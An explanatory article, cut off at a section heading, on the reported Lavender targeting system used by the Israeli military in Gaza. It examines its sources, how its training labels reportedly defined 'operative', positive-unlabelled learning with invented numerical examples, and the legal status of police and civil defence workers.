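# How the training labels for Israel's Lavender targeting system were reportedly defined and checked

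## What Lavender is and how its workings became public

Lavender is a computer system that Israeli military intelligence has used in the war in the Gaza Strip. Officers who worked with it describe a machine-learning program that gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They say a high enough score made a person a potential target for an air strike, and that the system marked some 37,000 people at its peak. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. It says Lavender is a general-purpose database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, and that a human analyst must identify every target (IDF, 2024).

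Hamas is both a government and an armed group. In Gaza it has run ministries, a police force and a civil defence service, which does rescue work. Its "military wing" refers only to the armed branch. Palestinian Islamic Jihad is a separate organisation with its own fighters. The targeting procedure that the IDF describes allows strikes on members of an organised armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. Under that wording, a police officer or rescue worker does not become a target merely by working for the Hamas government.

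Lavender marks people as targets, while a companion system called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike. Lavender came out of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which does work similar to that of the US National Security Agency or Britain's GCHQ. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, traced the unit's turn to machine learning. The Post dates Lavender to 2020, and three people familiar with the system described its scoring to the newspaper.

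### The April 2024 report and its six sources

The public first learned of Lavender on 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet, ran an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and had taken part in using AI to generate targets. The Guardian received the testimony before publication and reported it the same day in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024). That article therefore does not independently confirm what the six officers said, although The Guardian added its own sources on how targeting had worked in earlier wars.

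Abraham identifies five officers by letter. B., a senior officer, used Lavender and served in a target operation room. The army drafted him immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. He could see the marked names come in, how quickly officers approved them, and how moving the cut-off score changed the list. A. was also an officer in a target operation room, and C. worked with several of the automated programs. Abraham describes D. and E. only as intelligence sources and quotes them on the bombing policy, not on how Lavender selected names.

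Another source, whom the article does not identify by letter, worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender. He is the only person in the article who describes the contents of the training data from close experience. Abraham does not say whether he is one of the five officers identified by letter or the sixth. Several other quotations also carry no letter, so readers cannot work out the number of sources by counting quotations.

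The support for individual claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Who makes it in Abraham's report |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central part in the bombing | All six officers |
| The system marked some 37,000 people | Four officers |
| A manual check of several hundred selections, with a result of 90 per cent, led the army to approve wide use | "Sources", number not given |
| For junior targets, officers checked only that the person was male | "Sources", number not given; B. describes doing it |
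| Officers spent about twenty seconds on a name | B. |
| On days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold | B. |
| The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry | The man who worked with the data science team |

The claim that bears most directly on how the military defined its labels therefore has only one witness. B. says that the machine began to bring up police and civil defence personnel at times when the definition of a Hamas operative was broader. That fits the other man's account, but B. was describing the system's output in use and does not claim to have seen what went into it.

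There are still reasons to take the testimony seriously. Several of the officers were describing their own conduct, and some defended the practices they described, which gave them little motive to invent shortcuts. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another officer argued that a junior militant did not justify the manpower needed for a proper inquiry.

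The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's AI systems. They too described the scoring and the thin checks at the start of the war, but they did not describe who was in the training data. Many of them spoke anonymously, as Abraham's officers did, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two groups overlap. In September 2026 the Israeli-made film *NAZA* presented conversations with 24 anonymous military or intelligence whistleblowers, and the army rejected their testimony, as CNA (2026) reported in *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*.

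Nobody has published the list of people whom the military labelled as operatives, the program's code, or a report of any test. The Guardian noted that the officers' accounts lack detail on the kinds of data used to train the program and on how it reached its conclusions. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, pointed out a day after the report that it names none of its sources and that Fortune could not verify their claims. The evidence that a system of this type exists is stronger than the evidence about its contents. In footage that Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a commander from Unit 8200 describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants.

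### Incrimination before the war

In Israel's earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" only for a senior operative whom its rules allowed it to kill in his home, even with civilians around. Such a strike often killed the man's family too, which is why, Abraham's sources said, officers chose these targets very carefully.

The army uses the term "incrimination" for establishing from intelligence that a person is a lawful target. As Abraham describes it, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived, get his contact information, and finally know in real time when he was at home. Only the cross-checking establishes who the man is. The later steps serve to locate him, so mistakes in them concern his whereabouts.

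Multiple sources told The Guardian that officers would discuss the decision to incriminate someone and that a legal adviser would then sign off on it. The Washington Post reported similar safeguards for the "target bank", Unit 8200's standing list of infrastructure and people to strike. According to three people, analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five people said that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a proposed target before it entered the bank. Two people said that, until the war began, validating a Lavender prediction had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence.

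This work was slow. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, has said that analysts could produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel came into use. That rate was workable while the list of human targets consisted of a few dozen senior men.

After the 7 October attack, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240, the army decided to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. The Guardian cites prewar US and Israeli estimates that put the wing at roughly 25,000 to 30,000 people. Analysts could not incriminate that many people in a few weeks by the old method.

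"We didn't know who the junior operatives were," B. told Abraham, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. Analysts had investigated senior commanders individually, but if B. is right, nobody had done the same for most junior operatives, and Lavender's score was used in place of that investigation.

### Labels, scores and errors

The scoring that the officers describe follows a common pattern in machine learning. Suppose a piano tuner wants to find every piano in a town of 1,000 households, 100 of which have one. The tuner's customer list marks some households as piano owners, and each mark is a label. The training data are the household records from which a program learns to recognize piano owners. A feature is any recorded characteristic that can raise a household's score, such as an order for sheet music or a child in the school choir.

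The program finds which features are more common among the tuner's customers than among other people. It then scores every household in town from 1 to 100 on how closely it resembles the customers, so a household can score 95 even if no one has ever seen a piano there.

The tuner now has to choose a threshold, the score above which a household gets a letter. Suppose that at a threshold of 80 the program flags 50 homes, and 45 of them have a piano. Precision, the share of flagged homes that have a piano, is then 90 per cent. Recall, the share of all piano homes that the program flags, is only 45 per cent, because the other 55 owners get no letter. If the tuner lowers the threshold to 60, the same program might flag 140 homes, of which 84 have a piano. Recall rises to 84 per cent, but precision drops to 60 per cent, and the number of letters sent to homes without a piano rises from 5 to 56.

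The customer list can also contain errors. If the tuner used a loose definition of a piano and included some owners of electric keyboards, the program will learn to flag homes with keyboards too. An assistant who visits the flagged homes and uses the same loose definition will count the keyboards as successes, and the precision figure will be too high.

Lavender's labels marked people as known operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the people who spoke to The Washington Post, the features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequent changes of address and phone number, and a mention in Hamas files. The 90 per cent figure that officers reported from the check of Lavender's selections measures precision. It doesn't measure how many operatives the system missed.

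### Where a person could have judged

A human judgement is independent when a person reaches it from the underlying evidence and is free to disagree with the machine. An officer who sees only a name and a score has no evidence to assess. Access to the intercepted calls makes no difference if the officer has orders to accept the score. The evidence must also be relevant to the question being decided. An officer who spends twenty seconds listening for a male voice, as B. says he did, makes a judgement of his own, but only about the person's sex, which tells him almost nothing about whether a man belongs to an armed group.

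Judgement of this kind could have entered at several points, roughly in this order:

- when an analyst first labelled a particular person a known operative;
- when the people training the system settled how far the word "operative" stretched, for instance whether it took in a civil defence worker;
- when intelligence staff checked a sample of the machine's selections by hand, provided they went back to the raw intelligence to do it;
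- when the military set the threshold or moved it, which is a decision about how much error to accept across thousands of people;
- when an officer approved a single name;
- when someone reviewed a strike afterwards and asked whether the person it was aimed at had been an operative at all.

An error in the definition used to label the training data affects far more people than an error in one approval, which affects one household. The system applies what it has learned from those labels to nearly everyone in Gaza, and an officer who sees only the resulting score cannot tell that the definition was wrong.

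## How the system learned from lists of known militants, 2021 to 2023

Before the war, two officers of Unit 8200 publicly explained, one in a 2021 book and the other in a 2023 lecture, how a computer could find unknown militants by their similarity to known ones. The book does not name Lavender, and neither does the speaker in published accounts of the lecture. But both men described the kind of system that Abraham's sources later said they had used.

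### The book and its target machine

Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, wrote *The Human-Machine Team* during a year at the National Defense University in Washington. The book came out in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." The Guardian confirmed with multiple sources that Sariel was the author, and the book left a digital trail to a private Google account in his name, as Davies and McKernan reported in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*.

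Sariel opens with the gunman who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in October 2018. The man was not on any watch list. Sariel argues that no number of analysts could have connected the scattered signs beforehand, and that a machine alone could not have decided to investigate him. He thinks analysts and a machine working together might have flagged him.

He had seen Israeli intelligence attempt something similar during the wave of stabbings that began in autumn 2015. Staff supplied examples of earlier attacks and the machine searched databases for similar patterns, according to Amos Harel's Haaretz review of the book, as quoted by the writer Arnon Grunberg in *Synergy*. The review credits the method with preventing dozens of attacks a month, but the quoted passages don't include the number of people it flagged by mistake.

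Sariel proposed a "target machine" for full-scale war. He argued that an army runs short of people before it runs short of data, and he saw this "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them. A machine that produces names eases the bottleneck in finding targets but worsens the one in approving them, because people have more names to approve. Sariel wrote that such a machine could give militaries "tens of thousands of targets" and that humans would still decide whether to attack.

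The book includes a short guide to building the machine. According to Abraham's summary, the machine should take in as much varied information as possible, including images, mobile phone data, social media connections, battlefield reports and phone contacts. It would draw "hundreds and thousands" of features from this. The book's examples, such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone, resemble those that people familiar with Lavender later gave The Washington Post.

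Sariel wrote that humans choose the features at first and that the machine comes to find features on its own over time. An officer who adds frequent phone changes to the list of features has decided that they are evidence, and a colleague can object that people in Gaza change phones for all sorts of reasons. When the program finds a pattern by itself, that pattern can raise scores without anyone first deciding that it is evidence.

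Sariel models the partnership on *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying texts with a companion. He retells a Talmudic story about Rabbi Yohanan, whose study partner met every new idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. After the partner died, a clever student replaced him and gave 24 reasons why the rabbi was right, which made the rabbi want to die. By Sariel's standard, an officer who only agrees with the machine contributes nothing to the team.

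### Colonel Yoav's lecture

In February 2023 the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, publicly known only as "Colonel Yoav", spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI Week. He described a tool that starts from "a list of previously incriminated people" and finds other dangerous people within seconds, which he said used to take weeks and hundreds of investigators. The trade magazine Israel Defense reported his remarks in *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*.

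According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the unit takes "original subgroups" and calculates their close circle of personal connections. He said it then calculates relevant features, ranks the results, determines thresholds, and uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. The slides, which Abraham obtained, illustrate the middle of this process, in which the program takes in data on existing Hamas operatives, learns their features, and rates other Palestinians by how similar they are to those operatives.

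Yoav said the military first used the tool in its May 2021 operation in Gaza, where it identified commanders of Hamas missile squads. The number of people it found is less clear than some accounts of the lecture suggest. The Jerusalem Post reports that he credited "new digital methods" in general with helping to produce 200 "new target assets" in ten days, and Israel Defense reports a bank of 200 new targets. Neither says that all 200 were people. Some may well have been buildings, since the IDF also dates the first operational use of the Gospel to 2021. The only people The Jerusalem Post mentions are "at least two" commanders, one from the missile squads and one from the anti-tank units.

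Yoav also gave little detail about the feedback. If officers reviewed the intelligence behind each suggestion, their corrections would have added new human judgement to the model, but if they accepted suggestions because they had scored highly, their feedback would only have confirmed the model's own output. Yoav also said that the unit updated its systems 150 times in the ten days, and that its platforms had difficulty with "edge cases" in wartime. He was speaking of several systems, so the 150 updates are not a count of corrections by officers.

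Yoav said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions" and that the tools were there to help intelligence officers. This is consistent with the prewar rule The Washington Post reported for validating Lavender's predictions. His statement is evidence of how the unit meant to use the tool in early 2023, but not of what officers did that October.

Human Rights Watch, which studied the presentation and the book, believes that the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The organisation had no access to Lavender and could not determine which. The tool strongly resembles Lavender, since it came from the same unit, started with a list of known militants, ranked other people and used a threshold. The Washington Post dates Lavender to 2020, which also fits a first use in May 2021. However, the unit could have built more than one such program.

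Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program learns from some known positive cases and many people whose status is unknown. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes Lavender the same way in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. A legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point instead says the military built Lavender by supervised learning, which normally also gives the program confirmed examples of people who are not militants. The positive-unlabelled reading fits the testimony better, because no published account describes a list of confirmed civilians in the training data.

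### Learning without a list of civilians

A person who is not on a list of known militants may be a civilian or an operative whom nobody has found. Human Rights Watch blurs this point by describing unlabelled data as "negative". *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) discusses the same difficulty with a database of more than 4,000 proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. A biologist asked for proteins that do not do this can only answer "all other proteins", yet some of those belong in the database and have not been added.

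An ordinary classifier learns to distinguish people on the list, marked 1, from everyone else, marked 0. For a person with features *x*, it estimates P(labelled | *x*), the chance that someone with those features is on the list. But the military wants to know P(operative | *x*), the chance that such a person is an operative.

The two are connected. Suppose that the list contains no mistakes, so that everyone on it really is an operative. To be on it, a person must then be an operative and must also have come to the notice of whoever compiled it:

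P(labelled | *x*) = P(operative | *x*) × P(labelled | operative, *x*)

The last term is the chance that an operative with those features is on the list. Elkan and Noto assume that this chance is the same for every operative, as it would be if someone had drawn the list at random from all operatives. They write *c* for it. It equals the share of all operatives who carry a label, and the relation becomes:

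P(labelled | *x*) = *c* × P(operative | *x*)

Dividing the program's output by *c* therefore gives the probability that the military wants.

The same output from the program can imply very different chances that a man is an operative, depending on *c*. In an invented example, an armed group has 30,000 members and the program's output for one man is 0.03. If the list holds 6,000 of the members, *c* is 0.2 and the chance that he is an operative is 0.03 ÷ 0.2, or 15 per cent. If the list holds only 1,500 of them, *c* is 0.05 and the chance is 60 per cent. Nobody has published the length of the real list.

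Ranking people does not require *c*, because dividing every output by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But an officer cannot work out from the order alone how many of the top 10,000 are operatives. No one has published how Lavender's outputs became scores from 1 to 100, so a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of being an operative.

Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by holding back some of the labelled cases from training and averaging the program's output over them. When a person's features leave no doubt that he is an operative, P(operative | *x*) is 1, so the output should equal *c*. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial data points, with a fifth of the positives labelled. Using only 20 labelled cases, they estimated *c* at 0.1928, against a true value of 0.2.

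They also tested the method on real protein records, where it did better than the best earlier technique. They could measure this because people had already checked the 4,906 unlabelled records by hand and found 348 that belonged in the database. Without such a check, the usual measures of accuracy are misleading, because an operative who is correctly flagged but missing from the list is counted as a mistake. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct these measures, but only if the share of unlabelled cases that are really positive is known.

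### When the listed men differ from the men sought

All of this assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of all operatives, but intelligence services do not choose whom to investigate at random. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, state that most data of this type has some selection bias, for instance because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives the example of medical records, where whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on the severity of her symptoms and her socioeconomic status. A program trained only on diagnosed patients would learn most about the severe cases.

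The way experts search adds to the problem. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) describes someone who looks for personal homepages to label and finds the ones on her route through the web. An analyst who works outward from one commander to his contacts will build a list in much the same way.

To allow for this, researchers replace the constant *c* with a propensity score, *e*(*x*), that varies from person to person. It is the chance that an operative with features *x* is on the list. The relation is then P(labelled | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(operative | *x*).

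According to B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If the labels came from its prewar work on senior operatives, *e*(*x*) was high for commanders and low for ordinary fighters. The program would then have learned mostly from senior operatives but been used to find junior ones.

Another invented example shows the damage this can do. An armed group has 100 senior members and 900 junior ones. The list includes 80 of the senior members and 18 of the junior ones, so a senior member has an 80% chance of being on it and a junior member has a 2% chance. There are also two sets of people outside the leadership's inner circle. The first consists mostly of civilians whose phone records look like a commander's, perhaps because they work in offices that deal with commanders every day, but 5% of the set are senior members. Everyone in the second set is a junior fighter.

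| Invented set of people | Share who are operatives | Chance that an operative among them is on the list | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose records resemble a commander's | 5 per cent, all senior | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Junior fighters | 100 per cent | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The program ranks the first set higher, although 95 per cent of the people in it are civilians. Dividing by *c* cannot correct this, because it doesn't change the order. If an officer lowers the threshold far enough to include the junior fighters, he will include all the office workers first.

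How badly this affected Lavender is unknown, but there are reasons to think the real mismatch was milder. Yoav's method starts from personal connections, and a junior fighter may well be in regular contact with a commander who is on the list, though so may the commander's brothers and neighbours. "Not routinely" could also mean that the military tracked some junior fighters. Abraham's sources said that the several thousand names first entered into programs for locating people included all members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and all of Hamas's anti-tank operatives. That suggests the military had names from below the rank of commander early in the war, though the sources did not say how it had compiled them or whether Lavender had trained on them.

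The results from May 2021 provide little evidence of how well the tool could find tens of thousands of men unlike those on its list, even if it did well at finding more men like them. Yoav's examples from that operation were commanders, the sort of men analysts had long investigated one by one.

Statisticians have ways to correct for a biased list. Bekker and colleagues found that a program improves when its designers allow for possible selection bias, even if they do not know how the bias arose. But to get an unbiased result, according to the survey, designers must either understand how cases came to be labelled or make further assumptions. According to a more recent paper, *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods either need an estimate of each positive case's chance of being labelled or rely on overly restrictive assumptions. Unit 8200 would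 have had to estimate how likely it was to have noticed a given kind of junior fighter, which is hard to do for people it had not been watching. None of Abraham's sources mentions such a correction.

Human Rights Watch argues that positive-unlabelled learning is not an adequate tool for identifying lawful targets. Among other reasons, it says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork", since most of the data about a large population is unconfirmed. That is too harsh a description of the mathematics, because the method yields a definite probability when the list of known militants is accurate and randomly drawn. The criticism is fairer when the list is biased and nobody knows by how much.

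Its other objection is that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, while the program raises suspicion using criteria an algorithm derived from data, including behaviour that is neither illegal nor threatening. This objection would hold even if the statistics were perfect. In the first invented example, 60 per cent is the share of operatives among everyone with the man's features. The other 40 per cent are not operatives, and the output gives no way to tell whether he is one of them.

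### Who made the labels

Abraham's sources said that information on known operatives went into Lavender as training data, but they did not say who had identified these men as operatives. The IDF, which describes Lavender as a database, says its tools are based on existing intelligence sources that analysts have "gathered, assessed, and categorized". Together, these accounts suggest that analysts identified the men labeled as operatives in the training data, though neither Abraham's sources nor the IDF said so.

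Yoav's phrase "previously incriminated people" gives it some support. If he meant incrimination in the army's usual sense, someone had investigated whether each man on the list was a lawful target, and the labels began with the most careful kind of human judgement. But he was describing a tool as it stood by early 2023, and that tool may not have been Lavender.

The IDF's sentence is also about intelligence sources, and an analyst can categorise a report that mentions a man without deciding whether he is a fighter. Someone then had to turn such files into a list of positive examples, and that person may not have been an analyst or have looked at the evidence again. The man who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers, which is hard to reconcile with a list containing only men whom analysts had individually incriminated as fighters.

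## Who was counted as a Hamas operative when the system was trained

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, about seven hours after the Hamas attack began, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters in Gaza. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers. The New York Times reported the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), after reviewing dozens of military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. Abraham's sources had already said that the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank, and the Times investigation dates that decision to the first day of the war.

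Published accounts differ on who the new targets were. Abraham writes of all "operatives" of the military wing. The Guardian, working from the same testimony, writes of men "linked to" the wing, which could include many people who never joined it. According to Kingsley, the definition of a military target also included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and one intelligence unit looked for civilians who provided financial services to militant groups. The army was therefore looking at lower ranks and at people whose work was not fighting.

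The army needed names quickly. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told the cabinet that Israel had hit 1,500 targets from the air. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many targets. Ben Daniel (2026) recounts the exchange in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, citing a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth.

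The prewar target bank held only hundreds of militants and locations. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force struck much of it within days, and five officers said officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. Most intelligence units had very little time to build a much longer list, mainly by finding tens of thousands of low-ranking militants. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, a figure that includes buildings as well as people.

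This pressure might have led someone to use the word "operative" more broadly to get more names, but it is not evidence that anyone did so in the training data.

### One man's account of the training data

The evidence on the training data comes from the man who worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender. He told Abraham that data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he does not consider militants, was used to train the system. He also said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training dataset, which bothered him.

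His remark about civil defence workers is clearer than the one about ministry employees. A program like this needs records of ordinary people as well as known militants, so the team could have used a ministry employee's data without labelling him an operative. But he mentioned civil defence workers as an example of how loosely the team used the term. The natural reading is that the team labelled at least some of them as operatives, and probably some ministry staff too.

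Nobody else has publicly confirmed this. About two years into the war, Abraham said in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that the people targeted could include members of Hamas's civilian apparatus. He cited no new source for this, and he was talking about who could be attacked, so it adds little to what is known about the training.

The man also did not say when the training took place. The Washington Post dates Lavender to 2020, and The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm during the first weeks of the war. The loose label may have been a response to the rush for names in October 2023, or it may date from before the war, when officers reportedly still had to validate Lavender's predictions with other intelligence.

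He also did not say how many civil defence workers the team had labelled. A few dozen of them among many thousands of fighters would matter much less than if they made up a fifth of the list.

Some descriptions of Lavender leave out his claim. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak says that the program learns from "a few actually confirmed cases of militants". If the man on the training team is right, this overstates how carefully the military chose its training cases. Human Rights Watch has a similar concern. It says the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and has detained people merely for belonging to them. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know whether definitions that broad guided the training of a tool like Lavender, but it warns that if they did, the results would be biased in the same way.

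### Label, definition and threshold

Accounts of Lavender often confuse three decisions about who counts as an operative: how people are labeled in the training data, which definition reviewers use to judge the program's results, and where the score threshold is set.

A hypothetical civil defence driver has a score of 62, below the threshold of 70. If a commander lowers the threshold to 60, the driver becomes a potential target with the same score. If the training team instead labels some of his colleagues as operatives and retrains the program, his score might rise to 85, above the original threshold. If the only change is that reviewers decide to count civil defence workers as operatives, his score stays at 62. But any of his colleagues whom the program has flagged now count as correct results, so the program looks more accurate.

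The officers whom Abraham quotes were not all talking about the same decision.

| Speaker | What he said | What he was describing |
|---|---|---|
| The man who worked with the data science team | The training data included civil defence workers | The label |
| B. | On days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold | The threshold |
| B. | When the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine brought up police and civil defence personnel | Unclear: the threshold, the label or another setting |
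| An officer critical of Lavender's accuracy | It is unclear whether a former member or an unpaid helper is an operative | The definition, before anyone applies it to labels or results |
| A. | Anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed | The army's rule on whom to attack |

B.'s remark about the police is good evidence that Lavender flagged police officers, but weak evidence about why. He had just explained that lowering the threshold makes Lavender mark more people, and he said the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". The word "bar" suggests the threshold, but he went on to talk about how the army defined an operative, and a broader definition could have reached the machine through new training labels. The Guardian also reports that Unit 8200 adjusted Lavender's search parameters in the first weeks of the war. Any of these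 changes could have increased the number of police officers B. saw flagged.

Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers by mistake, because their communication patterns were similar to those of known operatives. But if the team had labelled civil defence workers as operatives, the labels themselves may have caused some of these flags, by training the program to give high scores to people who resembled their labelled colleagues.

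B. knew that some of the people the machine flagged were police officers and rescue workers. At least some Israeli officers must therefore have learned what these people's jobs were, though he did not say at what stage. He complained that it would be a shame to waste bombs on people who helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless*, imagines a simpler system in which a person writes the rule. The rule might select males of fighting age who are connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Elliott says that an analyst would learn little from such a model about whether a man was a lawful target, and that killing someone on its output alone would be reckless and criminal. But a lawyer could at least read the word "administrative" in a written rule and object to it. When a program learns from examples,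 the choice to include administrative staff is contained in a long list of names, and a reviewer would have to know who those people were to notice it.

None of the quoted officers says what definition the reviewers used when they checked Lavender's results. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says the system misidentified about 10 per cent of targets "even by its own lax criteria", which presumes that the reviewers also used a loose definition, as they may well have done.

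### How a wider label spreads error

Labelling rescue workers as operatives also puts other people at risk. The man who worked on the training told Abraham that even someone who thought the rescue workers deserved to die should worry about labelling them this way, because the program would then select many people with a "civilian communication profile".

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of fighters, 95 per cent of civil defence workers and 0.5 per cent of the rest of the public make a burst of short calls to many different numbers just after an explosion. If everyone labelled as a Hamas operative is a fighter, this pattern is 4 times as common among labelled people as among the rest of the public, so the program will treat it as a weak sign that someone is an operative.

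Now suppose that a fifth of the labelled people are civil defence workers. The share of labelled people with the pattern becomes:

(0.8 × 2 per cent) + (0.2 × 95 per cent) = 20.6 per cent

That is 41 times the share among the public. The fighters' behavior has not changed, but a burst of calls after an explosion is now strong statistical grounds for the program to raise anyone's score.

To see whom this affects, suppose that the territory has 24,000 fighters, 6,000 civil defence workers and a million other adults.

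| Invented group | Size | People with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 24,000 | 480 |
| Civil defence workers | 6,000 | 5,700 |
| Everyone else | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

The 5,000 people in the last row are neither fighters nor rescue workers. They might be nurses, electricians or people with large families to check on. No one labelled them, yet their scores rise because their phone records look like a rescue worker's.

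The pattern fits 11,180 people. If civil defence workers count as operatives, 6,180 of them are operatives, or 55 per cent. If only fighters count, 480 are, or about 4 per cent. A reviewer who used the training team's loose definition would therefore think the pattern was a fairly good sign that someone is an operative, even though it is a very poor sign that someone is a fighter.

The example uses extreme figures, and the size of the effect depends on the share of civil defence workers among the labelled people. If that share were only 1 per cent, the pattern would be about 6 times as common among labelled people as among the public, instead of 41 times. A real program would also combine many features, so it might learn that fighters and rescue workers form two distinct groups and be less likely to mix up their habits. But it would still give high scores to people who resemble either group.

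### Who is a fighter in law

The laws of war do not use the word "operative". In a conflict with an armed group, an attacker may target the group's members, and also civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. The law protects everyone else from direct attack.

Enlistment papers and ranks show who belongs to a state's army, but membership of an armed group is often harder to establish. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes a test based on what a person does. For the purpose of deciding who may be attacked, a person belongs to an armed group only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities. The guidance separates a movement's armed wing from its political and humanitarian branches. It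 treats recruiters, trainers and financiers as civilians unless they also take part in the fighting.

Someone who meets the test is in much the same position as a soldier. As Every Casualty's *Combatant status* explains, an enemy may attack him at any time during the conflict, even when he is not fighting, for as long as he remains a member.

Not everyone accepts the test. The report of an earlier expert meeting, ICRC (2008), has separate headings for combat function versus membership and for whether combat function belongs to the individual or the group. Critics object that the test treats the two sides unequally, because an enemy may attack an army's cook but not an armed group's cook, and that soldiers can seldom tell from a distance what a man's usual function is. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the guidance with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual,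 under which anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group may be attacked, whatever they do in it.

The choice between these tests matters for the cook and perhaps for the money changer, but much less for the people in the disputed training data, because both tests depend on whether a person belongs to the armed group. Working for a Hamas-run ministry does not by itself satisfy either test.

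Police officers are normally protected from attack as civilians. They lose that protection if their force becomes part of the armed forces, or if they individually join an armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. Israel bombed police stations in Gaza on 27 December 2008, at the start of an earlier war, and argued that the police belonged to Hamas's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded in 2009 that the police as a whole were a civilian force, but accepted that some officers might also belong to armed groups, which would make those officers lawful targets.

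Civil defence workers have a stronger claim to protection. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects them specifically so that they can fight fires and rescue people. Israel has not joined the Protocol, which deals mainly with wars between states, but the general rule also protects them. A rescue worker is a civilian unless he also belongs to an armed group, and pulling people out of a bombed building is not taking part in hostilities.

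The Internal Security Ministry is a less clear-cut case. The source involved in the training did not regard its employees as militants, but he did not say what their jobs were. Such a ministry can employ typists as well as armed men, and a single label for all its staff would hide the difference.

### Former members and unpaid helpers

The officer critical of Lavender's accuracy asked whether someone who takes no salary from Hamas but "helps them with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether someone who has left Hamas still counts as one.

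Whether a helper is legally taking part in the fighting depends on the help he gives, and whether Hamas pays him is not decisive. A man who regularly scouts Israeli positions for the military wing is taking part, while one who lends its members his car to visit relatives is not. Both might appear in the same chat groups and phone the same people, so a program trained on such records could easily give them similar scores.

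A former member who has really left is a civilian again, but it is hard to know that he has left, because he may keep the same friends and nobody has to announce his departure. A.'s remark about anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two suggests that the army's rule could cover such men. A. did not say whether a police uniform counted.

Six officers told Kingsley that Israel's databases of suspected militants, one of which was code-named Lavender, sometimes included outdated information. If the training team took labels from such records, some of the men it used as examples may have left Hamas years earlier. The program would then have learned partly from data about their lives after they left.

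### The case for a wider label

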